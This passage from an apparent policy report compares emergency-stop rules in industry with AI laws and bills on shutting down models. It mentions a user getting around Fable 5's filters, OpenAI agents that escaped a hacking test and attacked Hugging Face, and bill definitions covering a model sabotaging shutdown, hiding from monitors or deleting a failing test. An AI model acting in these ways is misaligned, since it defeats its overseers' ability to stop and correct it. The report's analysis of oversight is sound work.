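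The Western States Petroleum Association, which represents oil companies, challenged parts of the refinery rule in court in 2019. In September 2024 it signed a *Settlement Agreement* with the state, whose agencies agreed to propose amendments that would change how workers choose their representatives and reduce the number of plant alterations that need a new hazard analysis. The amendments would not change the stop-work clause, but it could apply in slightly fewer situations because the amended rule would ignore small quantities of hazardous substances.

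The California Department of Industrial Relations held a hearing on the amendments in January 2026 but has not listed an effective date. LAist's *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules* reports that the state's environmental agency has finalised its own version. Unions responded by backing a bill to put the existing worker protections, including the stop-work powers, into statute. According to CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026), the state Senate passed the bill by 30 votes to 9, but the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on 31 August. The existing clause is still in force, but the association may sue again if the agencies don't adopt the agreed wording within three years of the settlement.

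Europe's Seveso III directive is much less specific. It requires operators of hazardous sites to take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents, but leaves them to decide which shutdown equipment this means. This flexibility suits sites as different as a fuel depot and a fireworks warehouse, but makes it harder for an inspector to prove that a site should have had a particular valve. Operators of the most hazardous sites must also name the people who can start emergency procedures, and test their emergency plans at least every three years.

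### Cars, reactors and trading systems

The main stopping requirement in UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, applies to the car, and the regulation does not require drivers to prove that they can take over. The UN's vehicle forum planned to adopt a broader regulation in June 2026 that would also cover vehicles with no driver. The draft of that regulation relies heavily on a safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

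In the United States, only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may operate a reactor's controls. Operators must complete a two-yearly requalification programme and, to keep their licence active, work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Those who work fewer must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before they return, and those who fail requalification may need extra training before they do. The reactor's protection system must act automatically and be separate enough from the normal controls to keep working if they fail. The plant must also have equipment outside the control room that can shut down the reactor, in case fire or toxic gas drives the operators out.

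Rule 15c3-5 requires American stockbrokers to have automatic limits that block any order that would exceed a preset amount of credit or capital. The broker must control these limits itself, so that customers can't switch them off. The rule does not mention a kill switch.

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. The firm's compliance staff must at all times either have access to it or be able to reach someone who does. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades. It would have stopped Knight Capital's losses from growing but left the firm with the billions of dollars of shares it had already bought.

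Another clause of the European regulation might have helped Knight sooner. It requires a trading system to disable an algorithm that has repeated the same strategy a set number of times, until a designated person turns the algorithm back on. Knight's system made about 19,000 trades for each customer order, so it would have reached even a high limit quickly.

| Regime | Must a stop exist? | Who may use it? | Independent of the controller? | Proof of current skill? | Tests of the stop and fallback? |
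|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery | Yes, with exceptions | Anyone within reach | Must override it, but need not be fully separate | No | Inspection of equipment that wears; no fallback |
| US hazardous plants | A shutdown procedure | Qualified operators | Only through engineering codes | Refresher every three years | Shutdown equipment; no fallback |
| California refineries | A shutdown procedure | The operator in charge; any worker may recommend it | Yes, for protections that count as independent | Refresher every three years, plus competency tests | Shutdown equipment; no fallback |
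| EU Seveso III sites | "All necessary measures" | The operator decides | Not specified | Training, with no fixed interval | Emergency plans every three years at the most hazardous sites |
| US reactors | Yes, automatic and manual | Licensed operators | Yes | Yearly operating test and minimum shifts | Trip equipment, and emergency exercises |
| Automated lane-keeping | Yes, automatic | The driver, or the car if the driver doesn't respond | Not necessarily | No | Approval tests and self-checks |
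| US trading | Automatic limits | The broker | The customer can't control them | Continuing education, with no test of stopping | Yearly review of the limits |
| EU trading | Yes | Designated staff | Not necessarily, but separate staff must monitor trading | Regular evaluation by the firm | Yearly, including continuity plans |

### Skill tests without licences

The law requires some licensed operators, but not all, to keep their skills current. Reactor operators must, and airline pilots have to pass recurrent checks in a simulator. Most licensed drivers will never take another driving test, let alone one that covers taking over from automation. Other industries seem to need only a stopping device and some initial training.

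Some unlicensed workers must also keep their skills current. Staff who run trading algorithms in Europe need no state licence, but the 2017 regulation requires firms to train them continuously and evaluate their skills regularly. In California, refineries decide which operators are qualified, and must have a written procedure for testing competency.

Two practical considerations probably explain more than the licence does. The first is how much skilled work remains after the stop. A stopped saw needs no further attention, so its regulators can concentrate on the stop button. A reactor still needs cooling, and a trading firm that has cancelled its orders may be holding shares that are losing value. The second is how easily a regulator can reach the people concerned. A reactor has a small, known crew and an employer who can pay for their training. Testing every driver each year would be very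 expensive, and it is much easier to make a few manufacturers build cars that stop by themselves.

The federal rule for hazardous plants doesn't fit this explanation. Shutting down a chemical plant can take a lot of skill, and the employer could easily test the operators. Yet the rule requires refresher training only every three years, and the employer has to record how it checked that each operator understood the training, not how well the operator performed. If the accuracy gained in training halved every 6.5 months without practice, only about 2 per cent would be left after three years. Operators would lose less on tasks they do every week, but they rarely do emergency shutdowns that often. The rule's age may be part of the reason for these weak requirements. *SB 966* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Senate Rules Committee, includes the United Steelworkers union's argument that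 the federal standards have had no meaningful update since 1992.

The rules also differ in how rigorously staff must be evaluated. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can inspect a plant's requalification exams or set its own. A European trading firm evaluates its own staff and could count an online quiz as an evaluation. Unlike the reactor rules, neither the trading regulation nor California's refinery rule sets a minimum amount of recent practice.

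### Stops for people who have lost the skill

Several regimes require a stop that still works after operators' skills have declined, though none is worded that way. Regulation 157 is the clearest case, because the car must stop even if the driver does nothing. An emergency stop on a machine takes a single action, and a reactor must shut down automatically.

California's refinery rule pushes employers in the same direction. It ranks safety measures from most to least effective, starting with removing the hazard and ending with procedures and training. A safety team must make its recommendations in that order, and the employer can't reject one as infeasible because of cost alone. Employers must also consider automatic shutdowns when they analyse how people use the plant's controls. Before cutting staff for more than 90 days, or adding 15 per cent or more to workers' responsibilities, a refinery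 must have a team assess the effects, including on training and experience. The employer could still lose its most experienced operators after completing the assessment.

Regulators give the fallback much less attention. None of the regimes in the table requires a way of continuing the work that unpractised people could operate. The rules for European trading firms come closest. Firms must plan how to manage their outstanding orders and positions if their systems fail, and test the plan every year, but managing those positions still takes skilled staff. Regulators can reasonably leave out most other fallbacks, because a refinery that stays shut is expensive for its owner but usually safe for its neighbours, and safety law doesn't exist to protect production. That reasoning doesn't apply to services that people can't safely do without, such as desalination in Perez's scenario.

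### What happens in practice

The rules exempt some dangerous equipment. The federal rule for hazardous plants generally excludes petrol in unpressurised storage tanks, so it would not cover a tank like the one at Buncefield. In October 2009, petrol overflowed from such a tank at the Caribbean Petroleum depot in Puerto Rico, and the vapour exploded much as it had at Buncefield less than four years earlier.

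Companies also break rules that do apply to them. Buncefield was in the strictest category of Seveso III's predecessor, and a court later ordered five companies to pay about £9.5 million in fines and costs. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, the American safety regulator fined the company $21 million. Four years later the regulator proposed another $87 million in fines, largely because it found that BP had not corrected the hazards it had agreed to correct.

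Rules on who may speak up are particularly easy to follow on paper but not in practice. According to a legislative analysis on CalMatters' bill page, Chevron's refinery workers had raised concerns about corrosion before the 2012 fire, and managers largely ignored them. In 2019 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, reviewed that fire and three other disasters and found that worker participation had been inadequate in all four cases, despite federal rules.

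Strict licensing doesn't guarantee good conduct either. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that licensed operators had been sleeping on duty, even though the plant still had its automatic shutdown systems.

These cases suggest that a company can have the required device and still have little protection. In 2016 Merrill Lynch, an American broker, paid $12.5 million to settle charges under Rule 15c3-5. It had automatic limits, but the limit for one stock was 5 million shares per order, about 63 days of normal trading at roughly 79,000 shares a day. The cases don't show how often companies comply, because regulators mostly investigate after something has gone wrong.

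In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm, because the trader could dismiss a warning without reading it in full. By the time the trader noticed and cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

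## AI laws and bills on emergency shutdown

The European Union's AI Act contains the closest equivalent in AI law to the emergency stop on a machine. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a "high-risk" AI system be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to override or reverse a single output. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into some regulated products, such as medical devices.

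The developer has to build the stop function. Perez points out that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how a system should reach one. This hardly matters for software that ranks job applications, because the applications can wait. If an AI system that helps balance an electricity network is stopped, something else has to take over, and the Act leaves the developer to decide what.

Many systems that need a stop control are not legally classified as high-risk. The Act probably would not require a stop button for the agent that pays a company's suppliers, for example, because paying invoices is not among the listed high-risk uses.

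### Who can stop a high-risk system in Europe

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend its use of the system and inform the supplier and the national regulator without undue delay.

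A hospital that distrusts its diagnostic software therefore has to stop using it, but other hospitals can carry on until someone with wider powers intervenes. Perez also notes that the deployer decides whether it has enough reason to suspend use. The deployer has to rely on the developer's instructions for a model it can't inspect.

National regulators have wider powers but work slowly. A regulator that finds a system risky and in breach of the Act can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. Companies have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

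The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, puts the European Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can act on its own initiative. A national regulator that suspects a breach can also ask it to investigate, but the Office may take four months to say whether it will. That deadline suits a case about a biased hiring tool much better than one about an agent that is breaking into another company's computers.

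Under Article 93, the Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can comply by cutting off its customers' access, unless people have already downloaded the model's weights.

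The duty to provide a stop can also pass to a company that can't stop the system. A firm that puts its name on a high-risk system takes over the original developer's legal duties, even if the original developer still runs the model. The amended Act requires the original developer to hand over technical documents, disclose known ways the system fails, and give access for testing. It does not mention halting the model at the firm's request.

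### Application dates and the meaning of "competence"

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. According to the National Law Review, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The stop-function requirement and the deployer's duty to suspend are therefore law but do not yet apply. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's power over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

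The amendments did not change the wording on stop functions or overseers, so the meaning of "necessary competence" is still open. The best argument that it includes up-to-date skill is that the duty lasts as long as the deployer uses the system. Someone who can no longer recognise a bad output does not have the necessary competence, even if they were certified years ago.

The Act sets no refresher interval, test or minimum amount of practice, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. American reactor operators, by comparison, have to pass a yearly test and work a minimum number of shifts. Under the Act, an AI overseer could attend one course and then spend years approving nearly everything, and a regulator would have no fixed standard for showing that the overseer's skill had lapsed.

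The amendments also changed a more general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support "AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stricter duty for overseers of high-risk systems still applies, though a deployer could cite the change as a sign that lawmakers wanted training rather than proof of ability.

The omission matters more for judgement than for pressing the stop button. The Act calls for overseers to interpret outputs correctly and avoid relying on them too much. These are cognitive skills, which faded more than manual ones in the studies of airline pilots.

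### Korea, Vietnam and China

The table shows who may stop what under the main laws that Perez found to contain a binding stop requirement.

| Law | Who may act | What they can stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The deployer's overseer | The high-risk system in operation | When the overseer decides to |
| EU AI Act | The deployer | Its own use of the system | When it has reason to suspect a risk |
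| EU AI Act | National regulators or the AI Office | The system's availability | After finding a risk or breach |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | A general-purpose model's availability | When it uses its enforcement power |
| Korea, informatization act | The head of any central government agency | The system in operation | To prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea, AI act of 2026 | The science minister | A breach of safety duties, which may mean the service | After an investigation |
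| Vietnam, AI law of 2025 | The developer, the provider or a state agency | The system in operation | After a serious incident |
| China, generative AI rules of 2023 | The provider or regulators | Illegal content, or the service | On discovery, or if the provider refuses to correct it |
| China, human-like AI rules of 2026 | The provider or regulators | The service | After a major security threat, or if the provider refuses to correct a breach |

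Korea's older law has the most direct emergency power. The head of any central agency can order a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company could receive a valid order and have no way to carry it out. Letting any central agency issue the order makes it more likely that somebody will have the authority in an emergency, but it also means that no particular agency has to prepare for one.

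Korea's newer AI act requires operators to monitor and respond to safety accidents but does not specifically require a shutdown function. It mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement such a function.

Under Vietnam's AI law, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. Systems that predate the law have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authorities can halt any that pose a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

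China's rules are mainly about controlling information. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, which doesn't necessarily stop the model. The 2026 rules on human-like chatbots are broader. If there is a major security threat, the provider must limit functions or stop the service, and keep the records. Fines under those rules reach only 200,000 yuan, even when users' lives or health are harmed, but regulators can also shut down the service.

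### Voluntary frameworks and company policies

The risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, recommends that organisations have mechanisms for deactivating AI systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use, and that they make somebody responsible for those mechanisms. These measures are close to what the payment company needs, but the framework is voluntary.

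AI developers' own policies mostly cover whether to build or release a model. According to Perez, Anthropic's policy commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed in two of three scenarios about its competitors. Google DeepMind's policy provides for withholding a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's policy commits the company to halt development at a "critical" level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. None of the three policies covers stopping a model that is already running. Microsoft goes further in its standard, asking developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long that would take.

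A company without this commitment may still be able to stop its model. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, although its policy contained no such commitment. But outsiders can't use these policies to check how quickly a company could stop a model or who would decide.

A "pause" may cover little of a company's work on a model. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the critical level for hacking. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, but continued developing the model.

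### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found a binding stop requirement in seven. He counts the six laws in the table and California's AI Transparency Act, which requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Only three of the seven, those from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, target systems in operation.

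The proportion depends on how one counts. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, with similar provisions, and about a dozen are voluntary documents. Counting the chatbot laws once and leaving out the voluntary documents gives seven out of about 16. That proportion is less striking, but the seven include a labelling rule that would be useless in most emergencies.

Perez used two language models to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Nothing stopped the harmful system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents he kept. In 340 of those, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a means of stopping the system was possible but did not exist, and he classified the missing element as legal in 506 cases and technical in 126.

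COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is an example of a legal gap. American courts could have stopped using it, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending it. A 2016 crash in which a Tesla drove under a lorry is an example of a technical gap, because the car's Autopilot did not detect the lorry.

The results were very different for systems that act with limited supervision. In 30 of the 35 cases where such a system had no possible stop, the missing element was technical. This fits the difficulty of halting an agent across the six sites from its model to its power supply, but it is weak evidence about software agents because only six of the 30 cases involved them. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots.

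The finding that legal gaps are more common than technical ones depends heavily on a rule that required the models to label harm from AI-generated content that spreads on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Perez tested the result by reversing the 78 cases in which this rule had settled a disagreement between the models, which lowered the legal share from 80 to 68 per cent. But both models had also cited the rule in explaining 249 of the 506 legal cases. The legal share would fall to 41 per cent if all 249 counted as technical instead, and to 67 per cent if they were left out. Whether legal gaps outnumber technical ones therefore depends on whether a deepfake problem is better described as a missing takedown law or a missing filter.

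The language models also made judgements that people might dispute. Before Perez resolved their differences, the models agreed in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. He re-examined 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed the models' judgements in five.

Institutions such as companies, regulators and courts carried out most of the 241 recorded stops, while automatic cut-offs accounted for only 32. Their true share is probably higher, since people rarely report a harm that a machine prevented.

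### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government stopped two AI models in June 2026 without a law for that purpose. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5.

After someone demonstrated a way around those filters, a Commerce Department order of 12 June barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from both models. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Because the company couldn't check users' nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone.

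The order was an export control, which restricts who may receive a technology, so it was poorly suited to the danger. The halt was worldwide only because Anthropic's records did not let it check users' nationality. If the company had been able to check, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 and the method of getting around its filters.

The government neither published the order nor disclosed a specific national-security finding. Anthropic disputed the need for the order, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. Access returned in stages after the company trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method. No AI law had specified those conditions for a restart.

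The episode shows that a government can get a commercial model halted within hours if the developer is in its jurisdiction and cooperates. It is weak evidence that a dedicated law is unnecessary, because an export control would be much less useful against an American company's model that was harming only Americans.

### American proposals

California and New York have laws that require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law gives the authority that receives the report power to stop the model.

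California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down promptly, along with any training in progress and every modified version under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would order a shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

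The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the government order a shutdown. It would apply to AI systems developed using more than $100 million of computing, and to companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing outputs, end all user access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

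The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, or another proportionate one, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

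The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify compliance by audit or inspection. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. That may be too little to deter the largest companies, since one earning $20 billion a year from its models would lose about $55 million a day by switching them all off. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

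The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. As written, the bill might not have applied to either. It excludes events during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they escaped. The government could argue that an attack on a real company is no longer a test, but OpenAI had never released the research model behind most of the attack, so that model may not have met the bill's requirements on revenue and availability to customers. In the Anthropic case, a person had got around Fable 5's filters, and nobody had shown that the model had caused harm or pursued a goal of its own.

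Lieu and his co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. By early October the House had referred it to a subcommittee but had not passed it.

### Wrongful stops, disruption and abuse

An official with the power to shut down dangerous models could also use it on a harmless one. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration of a shutdown order, and the Secretary would have five days to decide. If the Secretary didn't respond in that time, the request would be considered refused. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

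Suppose a shutdown costs users and the company $50 million a day, and only one order in five is justified. If every order lasts seven days, five orders cost $1.75 billion, so the justified one has to prevent at least that much harm to make up for the cost of all five. If officials review each order after one day and lift the mistaken ones, the total falls to $550 million. Faster review therefore makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. Suspending an order during an appeal would save more money if the order is mistaken, but if it is justified, the agent could continue causing damage during the appeal.

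Stopping a widely used model could also disrupt hospitals, banks and utilities. The bill mainly addresses this through milder steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or suspending one account. The Secretary would have to consider these steps, and the risk to critical infrastructure, when writing the rules. Suspending one account is preferable if the danger comes from one customer. Slowing the whole model down is less helpful, because the delay may harm a hospital and still leave a malicious agent time to finish.

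The definition of a loss-of-control scenario could also be abused for political ends. It sets no minimum level of harm, so a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program might qualify. An administration could probably find such an incident at any large AI company it disliked. The requirements of proportionality, consultation with other officials, a report to Congress and court review would limit such abuse, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and no expiry for the order.

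The danger of abuse would remain without a new law, since the government has already halted models under an export rule with less explanation than the bill requires. A narrower law could be an improvement. Perez proposes that every order state its reasons and the conditions for resuming operation, and that it expire after a short period unless officials show it is still necessary. He would also require stop commands to be authenticated, because attackers could otherwise cause an outage by impersonating officials.

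Openly released models are the hardest to shut down. SB 1047 covered only copies that the developer controlled, and the AI Kill Switch Act is aimed at companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar interface. Neither could switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Supporters can argue that a law is still worthwhile if it covers the most capable models and most of their users. But it would reach cooperative companies more easily than people who intend harm, and some users might move to open models because nobody can withdraw them.

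Perez would let the overseeing agency send emergency orders to computing providers, model hosts and the gateways that connect agents to their tools. Such an order could stop an open model running on rented servers even if its user refused to cooperate. It would not reach privately owned machines, and it could interrupt service to unrelated customers unless it precisely identified the activity to be stopped.

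### Lost skill and manual fallback

Of these laws and bills, only the EU AI Act comes close to addressing lost operator skill in its rules on stopping a system, because it requires overseers to be competent and trained. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such requirement, so a company could keep the shutdown function working and still have nobody on duty who could tell which account to suspend.

Manual fallback gets even less attention. Perez found no AI instrument that requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. The EU Act allows backup plans as one way of making a system robust, but doesn't require them. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider requiring a move to "a backup system or an earlier version". That could keep a service running if the fault is new, but an earlier version may have the same fault, and neither preserves people's ability to do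 the work.

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the public a defined minimum service during an AI outage, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or supply water. This is more realistic than requiring normal service, as the ransomware attacks on hospitals showed. It would also give organisations a reason to keep some staff practised in working without AI, but no one would know whether they had done so unless the law also required tests of the minimum service.

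He also suggests delaying when some actions take effect, so that a late stop can still prevent harm. In the payment example, the bank's two-hour hold did this. The clerk needed no special skill to benefit from the hold, which would have worked even if the agent had ignored every command to stop.
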